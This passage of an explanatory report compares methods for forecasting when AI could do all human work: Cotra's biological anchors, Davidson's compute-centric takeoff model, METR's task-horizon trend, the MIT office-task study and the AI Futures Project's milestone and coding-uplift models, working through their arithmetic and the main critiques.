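3. Project how much better algorithms will become, since a better algorithm gets the same result from fewer operations. Multiplying this gain by the growth in step 2 gives the growth in effective compute.
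4. For each year, add up the weight of all the estimates from step 1 that developers could afford by then. The total is the probability that transformative AI is feasible.

The lowest anchor is the computation in one human lifetime. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second, it performs 10^24 FLOP over a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The highest anchor is the computation performed by the brains of all the animals in the evolutionary line that led to humans, which a review of timeline models by Epoch AI puts at up to 10^52 FLOP. Between these extremes, Cotra imagined training an AI about as large as the brain on tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years. Longer tasks need more training because feedback on the AI's performance takes longer to arrive. Cotra weighted these anchors and got an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

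If the largest training run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the compute used in the largest runs grows by a factor of g each year, developers will reach a requirement of R FLOP in log(R / (5 × 10^26)) / log(g) years.

| Computation needed | Effective compute grows 15-fold a year | Effective compute grows 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 2.8 years | 6.9 years |
| 10^35 FLOP | 7.1 years | 17.4 years |

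Raising the computing requirement by a factor of 100,000 delays the date by only about four years if growth is fast, and by more than ten if it is slow. This is why the method can produce a usable range of dates even when the requirement is very uncertain. Cotra's highest and lowest requirements differ by 28 factors of ten, but computing power growing 15-fold per year would cover that gap in 24 years.

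But growth that fast is hard to sustain. A 15-fold yearly increase might combine a 3-fold gain from algorithms with a 5-fold increase in actual computation. If computation per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, spending on the largest run has to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, if the largest run cost $1 billion at the start, it would cost about $8 trillion after 7.1 years. A forecaster who uses the 7.1-year figure therefore has to explain who would pay for it, or estimate when growth will slow and accept a later date.

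The starting amount in this example is already 500 times the lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP, yet no AI can do all human work, so some of the weight Cotra put on the lowest requirements should move to higher ones. Her scale also makes Hanson's 372 years look implausible. Computing power that doubles every two years grows about 10^56-fold in that time, while the top of Cotra's range is about 10^29 times what developers used to train the best AI of 2020. If computing power drives progress in AI, Hanson's date implies that replacing all human workers takes vastly more of it than evolution used. Someone could still defend the date by arguing that AI needs ideas that no amount of computation will supply.

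### Why Cotra's date moved

In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2052 to 2040. According to Epoch AI, her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative and more confidence that scaling up existing methods would be enough. The lower bar partly changed the event she was forecasting, so the twelve-year difference overstates how much faster AI progressed than expected.

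Later data revealed a larger error in Cotra's forecast, in how fast effective compute would grow. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander compared her assumptions with what had happened, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Cotra, and Davidson in a later model, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI measured 10.7-fold growth. Over five years that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

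Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured on a logarithmic scale. The forecasters expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure was 3.0. Once algorithmic gains are divided out, their forecast implies that actual computation would grow about 2.8-fold a year, against a measured 3.6-fold.

Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of her model. Her main source was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered that figure, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative AI that nobody has built. Using the study's figure unchanged would have closed less than a third of the gap between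 1.3 and 3.0. The rest of the gap arose because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while many remained for the most advanced models.

An error in the assumed growth rate can move a forecast date by a decade. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved to 2030.

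The model's range of dates was also too narrow. Cotra spread her uncertainty widely over how much computation AI would need, but Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research pointed out that she used single values for other quantities, such as the pace of algorithmic progress. Using a range of growth rates would have given early dates more weight. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast that Alexander considers typical of informed opinion in 2026.

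Alexander finds the history encouraging for forecasters, because correcting one or two inputs in 2020 would have produced a date that looks reasonable now. He also credits Cotra with foreseeing that progress would come largely from more computation. Her critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had expected a new approach to make such calculations irrelevant, but Alexander thinks none has appeared so far.

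But the corrected date of 2030 matches only current expectations. AGI has not arrived, so nobody can check the model's estimate of how much computation AGI requires. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that estimating this requirement is the hard part. It notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who has praised Cotra's model, kept its structure but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimate. Measurements of chips and algorithms show how fast developers are moving along Cotra's scale, but not where on it AI becomes able to do all human work.

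### From computation to a share of tasks

Cotra's model has a single threshold. Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model, published in 2023, adds the stages before it. He sets one level of effective compute at which AI could do every cognitive task, and a lower one at which it could do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value. The share of tasks AI could do rises between these two levels.

For example, suppose AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP, and each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points, so that it can do all tasks at 10^36. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI goes from 20% to 100% in four years.

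In the model, AI takes over some of the tasks in AI research. This speeds up the design of chips and algorithms, which makes effective compute grow faster still. According to Alexander, this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Cotra's original model had no such feedback, which is one reason that assuming a steady growth rate may give a date that is too late.

Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), released in 2025, connects a similar curve to the whole economy. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, and AI workers running on chips add to what people produce. Investors decide how much of the extra output to spend on more chips and research. GATE therefore calculates spending on AI, whereas the worked example above assumed that it would keep growing.

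In both models, the link between computation and tasks is an assumption. Davidson took the upper threshold largely from Cotra's anchors and estimated the distance between the two thresholds from indirect evidence, such as how abilities vary with brain size among animals. GATE's users can set the requirement for full automation themselves. Neither model uses a measured curve from the tasks AI can do now to all tasks, because nobody can observe the upper part until AI can do those tasks.

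The tests by Mertens and colleagues could supply some points for the lower part of the curve. But they cover text-based tasks, and a higher success rate on those tasks doesn't mean an equal rise in the share of all tasks AI can do. The upper part, which is missing, matters most for full replacement. In the example with 10^32 and 10^36, if the last 10% of tasks needed another 10,000-fold increase in computing power, AI would still reach 90% within four years, but reaching 100% would take about four years longer. Tasks that need a robot's hands may not fit on the curve at all, because training a larger model doesn't produce the robot.

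In newer models, forecasters have tried to base the compute requirement on something measurable instead of the brain. The AI Futures Project, for instance, estimates the effective compute needed for its Automated Coder from the length of tasks that AI can complete. This makes the requirement easier to update, but the forecaster still has to decide how long those tasks must be for AI to qualify as an Automated Coder.

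### What the models gave, and what their makers think now

Epoch AI's review compared five models available by the early 2020s. The definition of the event varies among them, and Epoch AI estimated some figures by fitting curves to the published ones.

| Model | What it extrapolates | Chance by 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Affordable computation | 47% | 2052 |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress in scanning and simulating a human brain | 25% | 2064 |
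| Semi-informative priors | Years and effort without success | 11% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | Economic growth between past changes such as the Industrial Revolution | 8% | After 2100 |
| Insight-based model | Major discoveries in AI since 1945 | 8% | After 3000 |

Models based on the details of the technology give earlier dates than models based on historical frequencies. Much of the difference comes from the long tails of the historical models, which leave a large probability that AI needs several breakthroughs nobody has thought of. The date for brain emulation is better read as a fallback, because engineers might still copy the brain if other approaches fail, but they don't have to copy it to build an AI that can do human work. Epoch AI's staff trusted biological anchors most and Davidson's priors second. Their weighted average had a median of 2089, which differs from the dates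 given by all five models.

These results reflect what was known when the models were built, and their makers have since turned to other questions. Davidson now works at the research organisation Forethought. Its page about him lists a September 2026 article arguing that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, but won't prevent it. His 2021 forecast, by contrast, deliberately ignored everything about how AI works. Anyone who quotes its figure of 8% by 2036 should give the year he published it.

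Cotra now works at METR and reasons mainly from the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she gives a 10% chance that AI will do all AI research and development by the end of 2026, with no people needed for either ideas or implementation. She thinks this is much more likely within three to five years. Automating AI research is narrower than replacing all human workers, and she gives no formula for the 10%. She thinks AI still lacks some abilities, chiefly research judgment and creativity, but nobody knows how many FLOP either would require.

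## How does extrapolating a trend yield a date?

Computing-power models depend on how much computation human work requires, which nobody can observe in advance. Trend extrapolation avoids this unknown by projecting a measure of what AI can already do. The best-known measure is the task horizon, the length of tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it.

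### Three inputs and a formula

The calculation needs the present level of the measure (*P*), the time it takes to double (*d*), and the level that counts as the event (*R*). Getting from *P* to *R* takes log2(*R*/*P*) doublings, so

time until the event = *d* × log2(*R*/*P*).

In March 2026 the 50% horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was about 16 hours. Suppose a forecaster decides that AI can replace a worker once its horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. AI would reach that horizon in about July 2028 at four months per doubling, or about April 2030 at seven months. If she thinks a working month of 167 hours is enough, only 3.4 doublings are needed, and the dates become May 2027 and March 2028.

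As with the computing requirement in Cotra's model, a large change in *R* changes the date only modestly. Requiring ten working years instead of one adds 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months at the faster pace and 23 months at the slower one. The doubling time matters more because the whole wait is proportional to it.

### How METR measures a task horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of research and software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

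METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure the organization used until the autumn of 2026. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed the task. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%. METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date and calculates the doubling time from the slope of the trend. A horizon of 16 hours describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

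To locate the crossing point, METR needs both tasks the model completes and tasks it fails. By May 2026 the best models were completing so many of the longest tasks that METR labelled any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The starting point in the example above is therefore best treated as a rough minimum.

METR had already enlarged its task suite once, in January 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error. Measuring the same models on both suites matters for extrapolation because, if a forecaster took the early points from one suite and the late points from another, a difference between the suites could look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

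The second enlargement came on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) published METR's results on a harder suite. The suite has more open-ended and much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

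GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, six months after the starting point, allows a rough check of the example. The horizon would have reached 45 hours by then if it doubled every four months, and 29 hours if it doubled every seven. The model's horizon of 40 hours, a working week, is closer to the faster trend. Starting again from 40 hours in September, a working year is 5.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach it in May 2028, two months earlier than in the first calculation.

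### How errors grow with lead time

Six months is a short test. The physicist Doyne Farmer and the economist François Lafond worked out in 2016 how the error of such a forecast should grow, and checked the result against the past costs of more than fifty technologies. They assumed that the logarithm of the measure rises at a steady average rate, with a random shock each year. If the variance of one year's shock is σ², a forecast made *T* years ahead from *m* years of data has two sources of error:

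- The shocks of the next *T* years add up, with a variance of *T*σ².
- The forecaster has estimated the average rate from only *m* years, so her estimate has a variance of σ²/*m*. She multiplies that rate by *T*, which multiplies the variance by *T*².

The total variance is σ²(*T* + *T*²/*m*). With six years of data, this is 2.7σ² for a forecast two years ahead and 26.7σ² for one ten years ahead. The ten-year forecast has ten times the variance, so its typical error is about three times as large (√10).

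If AI's horizon grows by three doublings a year on average, with a typical shock of one doubling, the two-year forecast will usually be off by about 1.6 doublings, or six to seven months, and the ten-year forecast by about 5.2 doublings, or 21 months. These margins hold only if the average rate never changes. They leave out the possibility that developers run out of money for larger training runs, or that AI begins to speed up its own development.

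The formula also shows how much using only recent data increases the variance. A forecaster who thinks the pace changed in late 2024 has a good reason to ignore earlier years, but that leaves her with about two years of data instead of six. For a forecast four years ahead, the variance rises from 6.7σ² to 12σ².

Estimates from short series change a lot. The UK's AI Security Institute, which measures horizons on cybersecurity tasks, estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months three months later, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Seven doublings take 56 months at the first rate and 33 at the second, so three months of new results would have moved a forecast by almost two years. Newer models then beat even the faster trend. The institute cautioned that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach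 any specific threshold.

The starting level is uncertain too. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months if each doubling takes four months. Since the newest points on the chart are the noisiest, he concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

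METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may rest on a few attempts. In a later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which moves a date by about five months in either direction if horizons double every four months. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. If METR's more skilled testers did the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical tester would need. METR would then have understated the newest models' horizons the most, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

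Past data alone cannot show when the trend will bend. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, whose doubling time keeps shrinking. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But the first half of an S-curve looks exponential, so a trend that fits an exponential well up to 2026 could still plateau in 2029.

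### Half the time is not good enough

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a chart based on only 50% success does not address the unreliability of generative AI. For example, a firm would not keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong.

A forecaster can require a higher success rate by starting the formula from a shorter horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon was about 4 hours, a quarter of the 16 hours at 50%. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 80% and even at 50%, so cutting the task length to a quarter made the odds four times as good. If that pattern continues along the logistic curve, each halving of a task's length doubles the odds of success. Reaching 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, then takes 6.6 halvings and leaves a horizon of about 10 minutes. Starting from that horizon instead of the 50% one adds 6.6 doublings to the forecast.

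| Required horizon | Success rate | Doublings from March 2026 | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 50% | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 50% | 7.0 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Working year | 80% | 9.0 | March 2029 | June 2031 |
| Working year | 99% | 13.6 | September 2030 | February 2034 |

Raising the standard from 50% to 99% therefore delays the date by about two years at the faster pace and four at the slower. The last row is the least certain, because METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, METR expects the 99% trend to resemble them.

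How much reliability a job needs depends on what happens after a mistake. A programmer can easily rerun the tests and ask for another attempt. But retrying helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could hand over the first third completely if they knew in advance which tasks those were, but otherwise they have to pay someone to check all of them.

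### Tidy tasks and real work

METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs, and gives three reasons. The human completion times come from people new to the task, and an employee who knows the project would often be much faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks also have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and results that a computer can't score.

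METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends but very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a hundredth of software's is 6.6 doublings behind. If both horizons double every four months, the field reaches any given level 27 months after software does. If the field's horizon doubles only once a year, it falls further behind, and the date for all work depends on that field rather than on software.

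The third point has the most evidence. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and real ones. The tasks involve no other people or agents to coordinate or compete with, and few of them require using a scarce resource sparingly or carry a penalty for mistakes. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

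The November suite included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Newsroom America, this is probably because developers train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. This training works well for code and mathematics but poorly for choices such as which research direction to pursue, where the right answer may take years to emerge.

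*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a Princeton test that came closer to real research. Researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers supplied their main research questions. For each question, an AI agent had six days and thousands of dollars of computing resources to write its own paper. The original researchers reviewed and rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed ideas that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them early on the basis of poor or synthetic data. When the agents' reviews of their own work found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. They also left over half of their budget for calls to AI models unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Still, a longer horizon on well-specified tasks would not necessarily fix failures of this kind.

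The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. Human judges compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept them. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. The agents tested at launch used models that are now more than a year old, so the score is more useful as the first point of a trend than as a description of AI at the end of 2026.

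A percentage can't keep doubling past 100%, so to extrapolate such a score, the forecaster can apply the formula to the odds of success instead. Success on 2.5% of projects means odds of 1 to 39, and success on 99% means odds of 99 to 1. The second figure is 3,861 times higher, which takes about 12 doublings. If the odds doubled every six months, AI would reach 99% about six years after the launch, in late 2031. The forecaster would need several later scores to estimate that doubling time.

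### Is real work behind, or slower?

People who defend extrapolation usually accept that real work is harder than METR's tasks, but they argue that a constant gap only delays the date. If AI's horizon on real work is a sixteenth of its horizon on benchmarks, it is four doublings behind, which is 16 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Ramez Naam accepts this arithmetic in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, noting that even a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings. His stronger claim is that the gap is growing.

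Naam, a writer on technology, uses figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own researchers' use of AI. He finds that the horizon at 80% success is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations of METR's chart gave horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected some gap, because experts who know their project can be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, but it had not expected one this large. Naam also reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

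OpenAI's figures at lower success rates fit the trend better. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, they went from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the horizon at a success rate of around a quarter must have more than doubled in seven months. That is compatible with METR's doubling time of 3.6 or four months and doesn't suggest that progress on real research has stalled.

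Both results can be right. AI may be improving quickly at tasks it used to fail but only slowly becoming reliable at them. The 50% trend would then be a poor guide to when people can stop checking its work. Or the four months from June to October may be too short to reveal a trend. OpenAI's average also combines very different success rates. Agents succeeded on 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models.

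The disagreement shifts the date by several years. Suppose the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks was about two and a half hours in October 2026, which fits the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. The horizon would then have to double 9.6 times to reach a working year. That would happen around the end of 2029 if it doubled every four months, or in the middle of 2036 if it doubled every year. To choose between these rates, a forecaster needs a longer series of measurements from real workplaces. At present only a few AI companies publish such a series, and they cover the kind of work their own products do best.

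### Thousands of ordinary office tasks

Mertens and colleagues at MIT collected worker evaluations that cover a far wider range of work and raise a different problem for task horizons. The researchers kept 63% of the 18,786 tasks in the government catalogue, those on which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. A model then wrote realistic examples of each task that contained all the information needed. The July 2026 version of the study covers about 12,000 of these examples and includes answers from 41 models.

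People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers to each example, without being told that AI had written them. They scored how a manager would see each answer, from 1 to 9. A 7 meant the answer was usable without edits and just good enough, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's. Across all models, 60% of answers got at least a 7, half got at least an 8, and 27% got a 9.

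If recent progress continues, the researchers project that by 2030 models will meet the minimum standard on 88% to 97% of attempts at most of these tasks. The range is 85% to 96% for average-worker quality and 78% to 91% for superior quality. They consider these figures an upper bound, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the same rate.

Putting the same data into the horizon formula would produce a misleading date. The length of task at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's figure. But doubling a task's length lowers the odds of success by only about 8% in this study, whereas it halves them in the example based on Claude Mythos Preview. A small improvement in quality therefore lengthens the horizon greatly. The fitted curve for all 41 models gives a horizon of about 100 hours at 50% success and about three seconds at 80%. A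 forecaster could get dates years apart depending on which horizon they started from.

Mertens and colleagues prefer to track the success rate, which improves much more slowly than the horizon. On tasks of an hour and a half, it rose from about 60% to 70% in five quarters. That raised the odds of success from 1.5 to 2.3, a rate that doubles them about every two years. Reaching 99% would take another 5.4 doublings, or until about 2036. The researchers' own longer projection similarly shows near-perfect success at average-worker quality by 2035, though they warn that a different curve could give quite different dates for success rates near 100%.

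The flat curve also supports an old objection by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, they reject the premise that the time a person needs for a task measures how difficult it is for AI. In METR's data, human time predicts AI's success well on software tasks. On the office tasks in the MIT study, it predicts little, and in about half of the occupational groups it has no detectable effect. Mertens and colleagues checked whether METR's very short tasks or errors in people's time estimates explain the difference, and concluded that neither probably does. They think the more likely explanation is that METR's tasks have more clear-cut answers.

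Even a 97% success rate in 2030 would leave out much office work. The study excluded tasks that require opening files, using software or talking with someone over several days, since each example had to fit into a short written prompt and each answer into 700 words. And if 3% of a model's contracts contained a serious error, a firm would still need someone who could find them, because nothing would mark which contracts were wrong.

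### Does any horizon equal a worker?

There is a case for treating an AI with a very long time horizon as equivalent to a worker. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) argues that agents fail less from a lack of knowledge than from an inability to string many steps together. METR doesn't count a collection of separate one-hour problems as one long task, so a 2,000-hour task would be more like repairing a complicated system in which every fix reveals a new fault. To do this, an AI would have to remember what it had tried, learn how the system works and notice its own mistakes, which are many of the abilities that today's agents lack. The AI Futures Project therefore called METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

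METR's trend did predict roughly how well models would do on harder software tasks in the autumn of 2026, so Witkin goes too far in thinking that it reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. But he is right that the chart doesn't show the point at which replacement happens. The forecaster has to choose that point, and METR's data give no basis for setting it at tasks that take a month rather than a year.

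The right figure also varies between jobs. A call-centre worker handles problems that each take a few minutes, so an AI with a half-hour horizon could replace her if it were reliable enough and could deal with every kind of call. Success rate matters most in her job, whereas task length matters most for a historian, who may spend five years on one book. Someone forecasting when AI could replace *all* workers needs the most demanding combination of length and success rate found in any job, including jobs in which people must win a client's trust or take over a project whose purpose changes halfway through.

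A time horizon measured on software tasks, however long, would not be enough to date the automation of physical jobs. A forecaster who wants to estimate when AI could replace electricians needs a separate series for robots, with its own current level, doubling time and standard of success.

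## How do milestone-based forecasts work?

Milestone models divide the path to full automation into ordered stages and estimate the gap between each stage and the next. Unlike most trend extrapolations, which assume that AI research will continue at much the same pace, they allow for the AI that reaches one stage to speed up work on the following one. The best-known sequence, from the AI Futures Project, runs from an Automated Coder (AC) to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and then to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could do all white-collar work.

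### Adding up the gaps

Suppose three gaps separate today's AI from one that can do all office work, and researchers working without AI would need two years to close each, or six years in total. If reaching the first milestone doubles the speed of research and reaching the second doubles it again, the second gap takes one year and the third takes six months, so the total falls to three and a half years. The first gap then accounts for more than half of the total, and a one-year error in forecasting it shifts the forecast date of every later milestone by a year.

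The project's scenario *AI 2027* relies on this kind of compression. According to a reader's comment on the AI blog Interconnects, its core argument is that people working without AI would need perhaps five years to get from an AI that automates research engineering to one that automates all AI research. Those five years would shrink to one if AI made research five times as fast, but only to two and a half if it doubled the speed. The forecast depends as much on the speed-up as on the length of the gap, and nobody can measure either until the first milestone arrives.

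Adding up the median length of each gap between milestones can give a date much too early. Suppose two gaps are each equally likely to take one, two or nine years. Their medians add up to four years, but the median of their total is ten, because five of the nine possible combinations include at least one nine-year gap. Models such as the AI Futures Project's allow for this by drawing random values for the uncertain quantities many times and counting how often each milestone arrives by a given year.

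The definitions of AC and SAR both compare AI alone with people alone, because the company has to choose one or the other. Suppose a company's engineers could produce 100 units of software without AI, AI could produce 110 without engineers, and the two together could produce 300. The company has an Automated Coder, but it would lose almost two-thirds of its output by dismissing the engineers. People can therefore still be useful at either milestone, which would not be true under full replacement.

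### Doublings that keep getting shorter

*AI 2027* (April 2025) forecast the date of its first milestone, a superhuman coder much like AC, partly by extrapolating METR's task horizon. One version of the calculation assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal criticized this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

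If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24. The first *n* doublings together take

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months.

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks toward zero, so even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total. By then AI could do tasks of any length, so it would have reached the forecaster's milestone whether that was a horizon of one year or ten thousand years.

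| Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 5% shorter | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 28 months | 24 months | 21 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 51 months | 35 months |
| Infinitely many | Never | 80 months | 40 months |

titotal also objected that the starting point hardly matters in such a model. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, or 21 months in the last column. An AI that could only do one-second tasks would need almost 23 doublings, yet it would get there in 36 months, just 15 months later. With a constant doubling time it would be more than five years behind. The assumption about shrinking therefore does most of the work, and the measurement of what AI can do now does little. METR's past data don't settle the matter either, since titotal could draw several quite different curves through them.

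Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found some real mistakes and unclear explanations, for which they paid a $500 bounty. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility. They also expected each doubling of AI's time horizon to take less time than the last, because someone who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year one, while going from an hour to two hours may require several. And if AI ever matches people on tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, which a constant doubling time can never produce.

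That is a good argument that doubling times will shrink at some point if AI is to match people fully. But it doesn't show when they will start shrinking or how fast, and the forecast for a distant milestone depends heavily on the rate. Changing it from 10% to 5% moves the outer limit from 40 months to 80, but adds only three months to the forecast for a milestone seven doublings away.

### Measuring the speed-up directly

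The AI Futures Project later looked for a measure less sensitive to this choice. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which task horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. Their favourite alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies.

An uplift of 1x means that AI doesn't help at all, so their simplest model assumes that the amount above one, (uplift − 1), doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x at AC. (uplift − 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028. Uplift would reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June 2027, 9x in November 2027 and 17x in April 2028.

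If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, AC would arrive only three months earlier. The other inputs matter more:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Uplift at AC | Doubling time | Doublings | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 5.0 | September 2028 |
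| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |

The 32x in the fourth row is the median requirement in the project's full model, though the project team thinks this figure is a little too high. The 1.2x and 4x come from experiments and surveys on present uplift, which give very different results.

In its experiments, METR timed open-source programmers on tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later study, which METR (2026) described in February, programmers from the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI (an uplift of about 1.2x) and new recruits took 4% less (about 1.04x), but the margin of error for each includes no speed-up. METR thinks the true effect could be much higher, because the programmers and tasks that AI helps most tended to drop out of the experiment.

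The 4x is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. Earlier METR experiments showed that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. METR (2026) also reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it had too few respondents and unsuitable questions to be very informative about risk. Code output is a more objective check. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used standard economic assumptions to estimate the resulting gain in a researcher's total output, and got more than 2x with every model he tried. But Kwa (2026) assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before and that code has not become more verbose, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Kokotajlo's 2x is a reasonable compromise between these sources,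 though none of them measures it.

The evidence for the doubling time is weaker still. In the Anthropic surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so (uplift − 1) doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthen this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, one of the models involved, was unusually far above the long-term trend. They argue that employees' exaggeration doesn't matter unless it has grown, but Kokotajlo himself thinks the present figure is nearer 2x than 4x. If the earlier 1.25x was about right, exaggeration has grown and (uplift − 1) has doubled only twice, or once every 3.5 months. The same proportional adjustment for Mythos lengthens that to about six months. Kokotajlo's median of five months, which he chose partly out of respect for colleagues who expect slower growth, would then be slightly too short.

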